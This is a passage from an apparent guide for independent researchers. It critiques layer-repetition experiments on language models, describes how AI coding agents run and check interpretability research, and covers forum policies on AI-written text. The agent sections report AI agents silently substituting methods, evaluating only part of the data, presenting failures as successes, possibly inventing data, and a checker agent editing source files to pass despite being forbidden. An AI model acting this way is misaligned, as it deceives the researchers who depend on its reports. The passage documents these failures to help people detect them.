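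The emotion gain is larger and nearly the same for all four blocks. These results aren't independent, because every block contains layer 33 and Ng tested them all on the same questions, but they make layer 33 a good candidate for a test on other emotion questions. In the newer model, repeating layer 33 alone produced 94% of the best block's gain in the emotion score. This conflicts with the earlier announcement, which described single-layer repetition as useless and effective blocks as about seven layers long.

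Ng released the search code and all four question sets in the repository *RYS* (dnhkng). The repository doesn't include the records of the earlier private runs or the code that generated the questions. Readers can therefore repeat the procedure but can't check the original search of Qwen2-72B in detail.

### A replication with 50 questions per benchmark

Nine days after Ng's first post, another hobbyist reported a much larger effect. In *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, xlayn (2026) used two AMD gaming cards to run layers 12 to 14 of the model Devstral-24B twice. The search and final tests took one evening, and each benchmark had 50 questions.

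| Benchmark | Original model | Layers repeated | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 11 correct (0.22) | 38 correct (0.76) | 6.4 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 24 correct (0.48) | 32 correct (0.64) | 1.6 |
| MBPP, programming | 36 correct (0.72) | 39 correct (0.78) | 0.7 |

For GSM8K, the standard error is about 0.07 for each score and about 0.098 for the difference between them. The gain of 0.16 is 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Only the logical deduction result is clearly too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

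The last column treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the modified model gained 8 correct GSM8K answers and lost none, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. If it gained 13 and lost 5, the figure would be about 10%. The net gain is 8 in both cases, so anyone reporting one should publish both models' answers to each question.

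xlayn also wrote that nothing had degraded, but 50 questions can't establish that. The table below shows how large a difference must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. It assumes that the models get about half the questions right. For the last column, it also assumes that exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions.

| Number of questions | Detectable difference, separate questions | Detectable difference, same questions |
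|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 17 points |
| 120 | 18 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 1,319 (all of GSM8K) | 5 points | 3 points |
| 12,032 (all of MMLU-Pro) | 2 points | 1 point |

A drop of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. One reader asked whether the model had become worse at other tasks, and a day later xlayn posted results from the full benchmarks. The modified model did much better on GSM8K but slightly worse in the other categories. The larger test strengthened the evidence for one of the uncertain gains and contradicted the claim that nothing had degraded.

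The logical deduction result needs a different check. The task offers five possible answers, so guessing would score 0.20, and the original model scored only 0.22. A 24-billion-parameter model that can solve half of a set of school maths problems may well do better than guessing here. It may have reasoned correctly but written its answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. In that case, repeating the layers could have changed the format and raised the score without improving the reasoning.

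The GSM8K score also came from strict scoring, which accepts only answers in a set form. Reading a dozen of the original model's wrong answers would show whether formatting was the problem. A significance test can't show this, because a change in format affects many questions in the same way and can produce a large, real difference in scores that doesn't measure reasoning.

The way xlayn chose the layers was also a problem. Selecting by arithmetic and emotion scores, as Ng had done, did not produce a better model, so xlayn added a reasoning score based on a small subset of problems from the same benchmarks as the final tests. If any problems appeared in both, the final tests were not fully held out. Even with different problems, the search favoured layers that did well on those particular benchmarks.

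The reasoning score could also depend on a single question. xlayn posted results for 38 configurations of another model, Phi-4. Their reasoning scores moved in steps of 5.88%, as they would with 17 questions. The original model got 16 right. Only two configurations got all 17, and they ranked first and second overall. Each reasoning question added 5.88 points to the combined score, more than twice the largest change in any configuration's emotion score.

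The search used too few questions to locate the edges of a circuit. xlayn wrote that moving the block by one layer made the effect disappear or reverse, but scores based on 17 questions can change this much by chance. The same problem affects the claim that different patterns of repetition give the model different modes, such as one for maths and another for emotions.

### The best of 667 configurations

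A blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things tested every possible block in Qwen3-4B in about nine hours on one RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. According to the post, *One Layer, +12%*, repeating layer 21 alone raised the combined score on Ng's 32 questions from 1.054 to 1.179. Repeating layers 14 to 35 gave the highest score, 1.202.

The model has 36 layers, which gives 667 configurations including the unchanged model. Even if none of the changes helped, the highest of 667 independent scores would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. So a gain that would be impressive for one configuration chosen in advance is unremarkable for the best of 667.

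Luck could produce a gain as large as the best one observed, which was 0.148. Suppose that repeating layers doesn't help on average but moves the score on each arithmetic problem up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 16 problems would then have a standard error of 0.05, and the best of 667 configurations would gain about 0.155 by luck. This estimate is rough because the 0.2 is an assumption, which could be checked against the individual answers, and because neighbouring configurations share most of their layers, so there are effectively fewer than 667 independent chances.

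Austin's Nerdy Things ran the same input five times, got identical output and concluded that there was no need to test for variation between runs. The output was identical because the model always chose its most probable next token, which removes only the randomness in generating text. The score would still vary with the choice of the 16 arithmetic problems, and rerunning the same 16 can't show by how much.

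In the sweep, repeating a single layer also raised the score above the unchanged model's for 14 of the 35 layers tested. This count alone is not evidence of a benefit, because if repeating a layer changed the score at random, about half of the modified models (17 or 18) would beat the baseline. All 35 comparisons also use the same baseline score, so if the original model happened to do badly on these questions, many of the modified models would appear to improve.

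The post reports that repeating a single layer works at 4 billion parameters but rarely at 27 billion, and concludes that layers in small models are less specialised. For the larger model, it lists the gain from repeating layer 33 as 1.5%, but that figure appears to be the increase in the model's size, which Ng gave as 1.56%. On Ng's larger question sets, repeating layer 33 produced most of the gain, so the contrast between small and large models largely disappears.

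The failures in the sweep are more convincing. Repeating wide blocks that began in the first few layers often reduced the output to nonsense, and many neighbouring configurations failed in the same way, which random variation in 32 questions wouldn't produce. The evidence that repeating the last layers does harm is less consistent. The post describes repeating layers from about 30 onwards as destructive, yet the highest-scoring configuration repeated all of them.

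The post acknowledges that the question sets are small and recommends larger benchmarks before anyone uses the method. A simple next step would be to test layer 21 on Ng's 120 arithmetic problems and 139 emotion questions, which would take far less time than the sweep because it would compare only two configurations.

### A gain created by a token limit

Another hobbyist tried the method on Qwen3.5-9B and at first found very large gains from repeating layers 0 to 3. Most of the gains disappeared when the tests allowed longer outputs from both the original and the modified model.

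| Task | Original model, 512 to 1,024 tokens | Layers repeated, 512 to 1,024 tokens | Original model, 4,096 tokens | Layers repeated, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Avoiding invented facts | 54% | 96% | 40% | 80% |
| Reasoning | 29% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | – | – | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the shorter limit, it often ran out of tokens before answering, so it scored zero on questions it could have solved. The modified model skipped the written reasoning and usually answered within 200 tokens, so the first test mostly measured which model finished within the limit.

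The corrected scores are consistent with 15 questions, five per task, of which the original model got 11 right and the modified one 12. On this reading, the modified model lost one coding question and gained two on avoiding invented facts. A difference of one question in 15 is almost no evidence that the modification helped. The hobbyist then gave both models ten harder questions about invented or confusing facts, and the models gave the same correct answers and made the same mistakes.

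Repeating the layers did change the model's behaviour, since it stopped writing out its reasoning. But increasing the test to 5,000 questions with the same token limit would only have made the false gain look more certain. The researcher had to look at the unfinished answers to find the cause.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, measured a similar effect under controlled conditions. They trained two versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model on the same data, and one version ran some layers twice. They tested both on two maths benchmarks, with and without budget forcing, a rule that ends the written reasoning 512 tokens before the limit so that the model has room to answer. The table shows results from two training runs.

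| Version | Average accuracy | GSM8K answers finished |
|---|---|---|
| Without repetition | 43.9% | 72% |
| With repetition | 48.2% | 76% |
| Without repetition, with budget forcing | 54.2% | 97% |
| With repetition, with budget forcing | 56.5% | 97% |

The rule helped the ordinary model more than repeating layers did. Part of the gain from repetition also came from finishing more answers, but some of it remained when both versions used the rule. Applying the rule to only one version would have overstated or understated the gain from repetition, depending on which one used it.

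The simplest precaution is to report the share of answers each model finished and to save the complete outputs. If the shares differ, the researcher can raise the limit or apply the same stopping rule to both models. As an extra check, the researcher can compare accuracy on only the questions both models finished, although these may be easier than the rest.

### Whether the repeated layers form a circuit

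Ng concluded that training creates functional circuits in the middle of the network and that each circuit works only as a whole. A higher score after repetition is consistent with this, but the leaderboard results cover only one repeated block and no repetition. A stronger test would repeat several other blocks of the same length, as well as versions of Ng's block shifted by a layer or two, and score each resulting model on the same benchmarks.

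In the discussion of xlayn's replication, a reader proposed almost the opposite explanation. The layers might do very little on most inputs, while later training might have damaged the model's reasoning. Repeating the layers could then help by disrupting the damage. Another reader thought it more likely that middle layers gradually refine the same representation, so an extra pass helps on tasks that need more layers than the model has.

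These accounts predict different results if the researcher skips the layers instead of repeating them. The model should get worse if the layers refine the answer and better if they do harm. Someone with the weights could run this test with the same questions and nearly the same code. A third suggestion was that several circuits of different lengths overlap. A repeated block might contain all of one circuit and part of another, and the total score would rise if the gain from the first outweighed the damage to the second.

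A Hacker News reader reran Ng's 72-billion-parameter configuration on a small, informal set of questions. The overall score barely changed, from 0.539 to 0.545, and the reasoning score fell from 0.636 to 0.600. The reader then ran layers 48 to 53 two extra times and reached 0.774 overall. They also reported that running the layers backwards made little difference, which would be surprising if the block had to carry out a fixed sequence of steps. dnhkng welcomed this as a replication, but the results support the general idea of repeating layers much more than the particular block Ng chose.

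Commenters pointed out that the idea has a long history. Work on residual networks from 2015 had suggested that many layers make small, repeated improvements, and that researchers could remove some or add more. SOLAR, a language model from 2023, copied layers of a smaller model and then continued training it. Other researchers had trained models from the start to run the same layers several times. Ng replied that SOLAR needed the extra training to benefit from the copied layers, whereas RYS-XLarge needed none. Testing every block of a finished model was still a useful addition, though a narrower one than discovering that models can reuse layers.

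*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, duplicated only the attention part of each layer, not the MLP that follows it. Duplicating the initial layers once or twice often produced a significant improvement, both with and without further training. Ng and the later hobbyists mostly repeated complete layers and found the best places nearer the middle. Both results can be true, but neither replicates the other because the methods differ.

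### Larger tests without retraining

University and company researchers have since tested repetition with full benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that simply running a block again, as Ng did, usually lowers performance. Later layers have learned to expect the stream after one pass, and a second full pass can move it too far. They therefore divide the change into smaller steps. With K steps, each one is:

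new stream = old stream + F(old stream) ÷ K

With two steps, the model adds half of the block's output, recalculates the output from the updated residual stream, and adds half of the new output, so the total change stays close to that of one normal pass. The result is then combined with the output of an ordinary pass to keep it closer still.

On a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, repeating four middle layers in two smaller steps raised the average score across 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Repeating six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.73. Across 45 combinations of models and benchmarks, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and six became worse. These results broadly support Ng's preference for repeating layers in the middle of the network, but not the idea that seven layers is a special length.

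The largest gain that Chen and colleagues report is 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. Their main results show the best configuration for each family of models, so selection may have inflated the gains. A separate test gives a better idea of the typical effect. They fixed the layers for a 30-billion-parameter model before scoring it on eight accuracy benchmarks, and the average gains were about 0.5 and 0.2 points for two ways of dividing the steps.

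Other studies also found small effects. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from a similar method that blends the results of repeated passes. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) searched for more complex patterns of repetition and raised overall accuracy on Qwen3-4B by 1.67 points, but did worse than a fixed loop on one benchmark. A test with 50 questions would not detect gains of this size.

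Sukthanker and Cameron also repeated layers in Qwen3-8B without retraining it. They used separate text, rather than benchmark questions, to choose the block of layers to repeat. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If repetition had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time on GSM8K and 74% of the time on MATH-500. The GSM8K result is compatible with a small benefit, but neither result meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

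Even a real gain may not justify the extra computation, because the model has to run the added layers for every token. Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500, compared with 76.6% for the modified Qwen3-8B, and took about 1.3 times as long. Someone with enough memory for the larger model would probably do better to use it. Repetition makes more sense when memory is the main limit, because software can reuse the stored weights and needs extra memory only for the attention cache.

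## Using AI agents to run and check experiments

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write files, run programs and read the results. If someone gives it a question about a model, it can write the patching code, run it, draw the charts and draft the report. Cohen had long rejected AI-written code as bloated and full of errors, and in *Claude the scientist(?)* dates the change to about March 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to try out new ideas by hand or ask a student to do so. The same step now takes only "Claude Code [Anthropic's coding agent], and a few days of GPU time".

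Interpretability research suits AI agents well. According to the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, most of the experiments run on a computer with only a model and some computing power, and can test a claim directly by changing the model. The *Agentic Interpretability Guide* for Schacht's library, mlxterp, describes loops of experiments that an agent can run overnight.

Checking experiments has not become cheaper as quickly as running them. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes using Claude to look for better ways to train sparse autoencoders, but could not show decisively that Claude's ideas worked on real language models. Properly testing a single change could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

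### Whole projects in six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and additional credit for graphics cards. The papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

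The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or invented, then presented negative results as findings even though the tests were too small to detect an effect. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

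Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and newer models have come out since. The study shows which failures to look for but provides little evidence of how common they are.

### What goes wrong in agents' experiments

Agents sometimes replace the planned method with a more familiar one. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering experiment that called for Recursive Feature Machines. Claude Code instead used contrastive activation addition, which builds a steering vector from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. Both methods can produce a vector that changes the model's output, so the results alone might not reveal the swap.

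Time limits can also lead agents to replace the planned method with a simpler one. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four machine-learning projects, three of which failed. One plan was to train two parts together, a network that predicts its environment and a planner that searches through possible futures. When the run approached its time limit with 1% of the training done, Claude Code began rewriting the script around a simpler standard method, which would no longer have tested the original idea.

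An agent may also calculate a score on only part of the data. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a study of how a model predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but it had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The human judge found no problem. A second agent followed the instructions and used the full dataset. It reran the work three times and found a discrepancy each time, with a replicated value of 0.72, which is 9% above the original and outside the 5% difference the checkers allowed.

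The shortcut made the circuit look worse, so the agent gained nothing from it. The original number was also imprecise. If the correlation was calculated across examples, using only 20 would give it a standard error of about 0.13, so any value from 0.53 to 0.79 would have been unsurprising. A reader who assumed the score covered the full dataset would have trusted it too much.

Remembered conclusions are harder to detect. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. One was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). When the team asked Claude about this circuit without any experiments, it listed individual heads and their published roles.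 During the experiments, it never said that it recognised the task, and it mostly described the heads in different words from the original paper.

To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed their results with scrambled ones:

result given to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

An agent working from memory alone would be about equally accurate at every α. This agent's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so it did use the evidence. Its accuracy hardly fell at lower values, either because it filled in missing information from memory or because the real pattern was still visible. Researchers can run a simple version of this test by giving an agent fully scrambled results and checking whether it still reaches the expected conclusion.

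The published answers were not always right either. One paper labelled a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't consistently help. A version of Claude that received a fixed set of results did about as well. Barez and colleagues likewise report that current interpretability tools have not clearly helped such agents.

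Agents also describe failures as successes. When an agent tried to replicate the IOI study, it tested its circuit with this score:

performance retained = circuit's average logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference × 100%

A circuit that accounted for the whole behaviour would score about 100%. This one scored −4.2%, meaning that on its own it slightly favoured the wrong name. The report nevertheless concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding.

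Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* gives more examples from the company's own work. Agents called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", although always answering yes on a balanced yes-or-no task scores 0.67. They emphasised the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, and accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug. An agent that could not download a dataset might invent data showing the expected trend. Trehan and Chopra trace some false successes to their agents evaluating experiments by reading other agents' summaries instead of the raw logs.

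### MechEvalAgent

Bai and colleagues found the acronym and IOI errors with MechEvalAgent, a set of agents that check interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 outputs: ten replications of known results by agents, ten agent studies of open-ended questions, and ten code repositories from human researchers. The checks fall under three headings:

- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
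- Reproducibility: whether the code runs and a new agent gets the same results. This agent can see the plan and code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds for at least one example on another model and on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Each check ends in a pass or a fail. Human judges used the same checklists, so the team could compare the judges' verdicts with MechEvalAgent's.

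| Type of output | Checks passed | Agreement with human judges | Time per human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replications by agents | 75.0% | 86.4% | 1.0 hours |
| Open-ended studies by agents | 75.7% | 80.5% | 2.3 hours |
| Human repositories | 78.9% | 80.5% | 3.35 hours |

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These rates don't measure how many findings were wrong, because an output needed only one failed check to be counted, and a check counted as failed if any of three automated runs failed it. If ten independent checks each wrongly failed sound work 10% of the time, about 65% of sound projects would fail at least one. Some of the reproducibility failures were code blocks that crashed and the agent then fixed.

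The most common coherence failure was a missing measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. All 20 agent outputs lacked one, as did four of the ten human repositories. In seven of the 30 outputs, the code did not follow the plan. One human repository lacked the code for attacks whose results appeared in the paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the human judges found, plus 51 that they did not. In one of the 20 it missed, the report on a study of multilingual instructions presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the full task, but the score came from translation alone.

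Some of the 51 additional failures probably matter little, and many may concern untidy code rather than wrong results. One check was for code that repeated earlier code without adding anything. On this check, MechEvalAgent often reported a problem where the judges did not, and they agreed on only 30 to 40% of outputs, leaving about 20 disagreements.

The team also tested two versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run code, one that read only the report and one that could also read the code. Their agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Both versions wrongly failed too many outputs, partly because some questions, such as whether a second run gives the same numbers, can't be answered without running the code. The result shows that these checks require running the code, though reading a report may still be useful.

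The human verdicts are a weak standard. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each output had only one judge, so there was no independent opinion when the judge and MechEvalAgent disagreed. The judges were also rating their own team's tool when they scored its explanations above 4.7 out of 5.

MechEvalAgent also made some of the errors it was meant to catch. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. At other times it ran only selected functions or altered the code it had copied. The developers restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that the field still lacks tools for checking such evaluators.

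Even so, automated checks save a lot of time. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's output and about an hour for a human repository, while the human judges averaged 2.2 hours. If a quarter of experiments contain a serious error, someone who goes from 4 experiments a month to 40 will get ten flawed results a month instead of one. At 2.2 hours each, checking all 40 by hand would take 88 hours.

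### Mechanist

Wang and colleagues built Mechanist to run interpretability research from hypothesis to conclusion. It has a library of 32 methods with instructions for using them, and a separate agent that verifies results. They compared it with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. For each of 16 recent papers, the systems received only the central claim, without the paper or its code, and each had to design and run its own test.

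Three human experts scored the 48 attempts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them separately with the same criteria.

| Criterion | What the judges looked for | Mechanist's score from the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate training and test sets, enough data | 87.2% |
| Design | Suitable methods and controls, real interventions for causal claims | 83.3% |
| Execution | The specified data, models and resources, with no silent substitutions | 92.2% |
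| Analysis | Sound statistics, results traceable to actual runs | 86.5% |

Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist, and AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower. Both AI judges also ranked Mechanist first overall, but the AI-judged gaps were smaller in the published breakdown. The human experts ranked it first in all nine research topics, while the AI-judged results put it first in five. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts noticed subtler errors. If the experts could tell which system had produced an attempt, that might also have influenced them.

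These scores measure how carefully each system worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up. Every claim came from a paper, so the systems had the expected result in advance. Adding some false claims would test whether the systems could reject them.

One of Mechanist's studies shows why people still need to check the details. It fine-tuned a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, removed the answers that another model judged unsafe, and trained a "student" on the rest. The student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 20.3% before training to 48.6% after. Experiments of this kind normally start the teacher and student from the same model. The main text lists Qwen3.5-9B as the starting model for both, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the teacher. The training logs should show which is right.

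### A reality check for apparent breakthroughs

People without research experience face a related problem when a chatbot assures them that they have made an important discovery. eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, proposes three steps for them:

1. Give a written summary and the evidence to a leading model that has not seen the project, with memory and personalisation turned off. Ask whether the work is valid and novel, whether the maths is correct, and whether its author may have been fooled. Don't say that the work is yours, and decide beforehand how much weight the answer will carry.
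2. State a specific hypothesis that makes a numerical prediction. Design an experiment that could prove it wrong, register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly, and then run it.
3. Write the shortest clear account possible, link to the registration, data and analysis, and politely ask for feedback.

eggsyntax also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may explain the criticism away.

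Several commenters doubted the first step. One tried the prompt on a deliberately dubious essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's opinion. eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. These models are now old, but the step has another weakness for interpretability. A model that reads only a summary has the same limitation as the version of MechEvalAgent that read only reports. It is better to let the new model run the code, if there is any.

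Another commenter objected that the second step would exclude much real science, such as observational studies and building instruments. In interpretability, it would have excluded the first posts on the logit lens and on glitch tokens, which began with odd observations. eggsyntax agreed with much of this, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception to skip the step. The step makes more sense for causal claims than for reports of odd observations that others can easily reproduce.

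A third objection was that a result can be correct and new without mattering to anyone. eggsyntax considered importance too subjective for a short test. The commenter also recommended asking a model to search for earlier work instead of asking it whether an idea is novel, because models too readily answer yes to that question. An hour's search is probably worthwhile for someone about to spend weeks on a project.

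### A working routine

The researcher should write the plan before the agent writes any code. For the earlier claim that head 3 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B drives a particular feature, the plan might require the feature's activity to fall by at least 30% under both zero and mean ablation, on 500 prompts not used to choose the feature. The plan should also list what the agent may not change without asking, including the model, the method and the number of prompts. Saving a dated copy makes later changes visible.

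The agent needs to keep records that someone else can check. Goodfire recommends notebooks, which store the code next to its output. Trehan and Chopra told their agent to end every session by recording what it had done, which decisions it had made and why, and which files it had changed, without overwriting earlier entries. The records should include the result for each prompt, so that a reader can easily see when a score is based on only 20 examples.

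Errors should stop the program so that problems are obvious at once. In published standing instructions for coding agents, the researcher butanium tells them not to hide failures or use dummy data. In one output that Bai and colleagues examined, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium when another model failed to load, and the human judge criticised the change as unexplained.

Next, a fresh agent reruns the experiment from the plan, code and data, without access to the report. It should work on a copy, because checkers sometimes edit files. A model from another company is preferable, since two sessions of the same model may share memories and tendencies. Researchers have to set up these reruns themselves until a shared service offers them. They can test the checker by planting an error, such as a line that limits the data to 20 examples, and seeing whether it detects the error.

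Finally, the researcher personally checks the step the conclusion depends on. For head 3, the researcher reads the code that selects the prompts and replaces the head's output, looks at the feature's activity on a dozen prompts before and after the replacement, and recalculates the average from the saved values. A commenter on eggsyntax's post whose organisation builds research agents tells the agents to treat any surprising result as a bug until they have searched the code for one, a rule that also works for people, particularly when they get the result they hoped for.

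## Publishing and getting criticism

Even a carefully checked experiment benefits from readers who did not help design it. An independent researcher can get comments on a forum within hours or wait months for a journal's reviewers. The faster outlets generally check less before publication, and some make corrections hard for later readers to find.

### Where independent work appears

| Outlet | Main readers | Check before publication | First criticism | Corrections |
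|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | AI safety researchers and a wider public interested in reasoning | Moderators review a newcomer's first post, and software screens for AI-written text | Hours to days | Comments stay below the post, which its author can edit |
| Alignment Forum | Mostly alignment researchers | Only members can post directly | Hours to days | Same as on LessWrong |
| Discord groups | Members of the group | Usually none | Minutes to hours | Soon buried in the chat |
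| Hacker News | Programmers and people in the technology industry | None for accuracy | Hours | Stay in the discussion, apart from the work itself |
| arXiv | Researchers in the field | Moderators check the subject and basic standards, not the results | The site has no comments | The author can add a new version, and old ones stay available |
| Workshops | Specialists at a conference | Short review, usually by two or three people | Weeks | Depend on the authors |
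| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Machine-learning researchers | Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims | Weeks to months | Reviews are public, and authors revise in response |

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share software and many of their posts. Readers vote on each post, and the total affects how many people see it. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score based on its own members' votes, which reflects specialist opinion a little better. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has 151 points on LessWrong, 62 on the Alignment Forum, and 41 comments. Both scores mix several judgements, including whether a post is interesting, useful, well written and correct.

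LessWrong also has an annual review, in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, write reviews of them and vote on a ranking. By then, readers may know whether anyone has used a method or failed to reproduce a result, though reviewers don't have to run any code. A prediction market linked from the DeepMind post gave the post a 45% chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025. The review partly makes up for hasty early votes, but it depends on someone remembering the post, so a sound result that few people noticed at the time will probably not get a second look.

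### LessWrong's rules on AI-written text

By early 2025 LessWrong was receiving more and more posts that looked AI-written. In March it told authors that they could use a model as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words.

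Authors also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later acknowledged that this was effectively a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

In March 2026 they replaced these rules with a system of marked blocks. An author can include AI-written text of any length, but it has to go into a block whose heading names the model. The rules for established users depend on what the model did:

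| What the model did | What the author has to do |
|---|---|
| Found sources, helped with the research or criticised a draft | Write the text personally; no block needed |
| Suggested changes to a few individual sentences | Nothing |
| Transcribed dictation and tidied it lightly | Nothing |
| Translated the author's own text word for word | Ask for no rewriting or embellishment |
| Rewrote several sentences in a row or added paragraphs | Put the passage in a marked block |

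Software scores the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators used to be more lenient with established users, but the new policy treats their posts much like those of newcomers. The policy also lowers the threshold.

The rules are stricter for a first post. First-time writers may not use any AI text, according to a note now at the top of the 2025 policy. In the 2026 policy, the moderators call their approach to first-time users close to a complete ban and say they are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post made up largely of marked blocks. First-time posters would be wise to write every sentence themselves.

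### Arguments for and against the rules

The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as testimony, an honest account of what its author believes and noticed. A model asked to improve a draft often adds qualifications or swaps words in ways the author doesn't catch. In an interpretability post, it might change "head 3 seemed to matter on the prompts I looked at" to "head 3 drives the behaviour". A reader might then ask the author to justify confidence the author may not have.

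The other argument is about readers' time. Fluent text used to be weak evidence that someone had thought about a subject, but people can now use models to produce it with almost no effort. The moderators publish the posts they reject and tell critics to read some before asking for looser rules. One moderator described the new policy as almost strictly more permissive than the old one, because authors now have an approved place for AI text.

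Voting bad posts down, as critics suggest, would work less well for text that looks good at first. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a commenter described a post they considered vapid and obviously AI-written, which spent several hours on the front page of Hacker News with more than 70 votes. This is a single example, and the commenter was guessing that AI wrote the text, but it suggests that votes alone don't reliably filter out such posts.

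Another complaint is that the line between light and heavy editing is subjective. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, dictates rough drafts and has Gemini write them up in his style before he edits them. He feared having to mark several popular posts as AI text, but the moderators looked at them and found them acceptable. One reader concluded that Nanda had a different rule from everyone else, which made sense given his record but was not what the policy said. An unknown author with the same habits couldn't count on a moderator looking at their earlier work.

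Automatic detection can also reject people who wrote their own text. One critic cited a 2025 study in which the detector GPTZero gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. This average isn't the share of human essays a site would reject, because a site rejects only those that score above its threshold, and the average could come from many low scores or a few high ones. Even a 1% error rate would matter at LessWrong, where another critic counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. If software with that error rate checked 500 human-written posts a month, it would wrongly reject five.

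The most serious objection for independent researchers is that they have to do good research and also persuade people to read a new post marked as AI-written. The critic who raised it saw little reason to spend weeks guiding an agent through a careful study if readers would group it with unedited chatbot essays. The critic proposed letting users with a good record post AI text on trust, and withdrawing that permission if the posts turned out to be poor.

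A moderator answered that the site restricts AI only in the text, not in the research itself. Someone whose agent ran every experiment can still describe the results in their own words without marking anything. The rule therefore adds fairly little work for most newcomers, perhaps a few hours of writing. It is harder on people who write poorly in English or have never heard of it, since software may reject their post before anyone looks at the data.

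The answer also shows that the rule has little to do with accuracy. A post passes if a researcher accepts an agent's false conclusion and describes it in their own words, but needs a marked block if they rerun every experiment and let a model write the report. One commenter suggested a label for AI-generated facts that nobody had checked. That would be more useful to someone reading an interpretability result, but software can't detect from the prose whether anyone checked the facts. Readers still have to check the experiment, although the rule protects their attention reasonably well.

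### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that also publishes work on AI safety, first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Conscientious users added unnecessary disclosures, while some people posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the moderators stopped asking for disclosures. The site now scores each post with software called Pangram and either leaves the post unlabelled or labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written.

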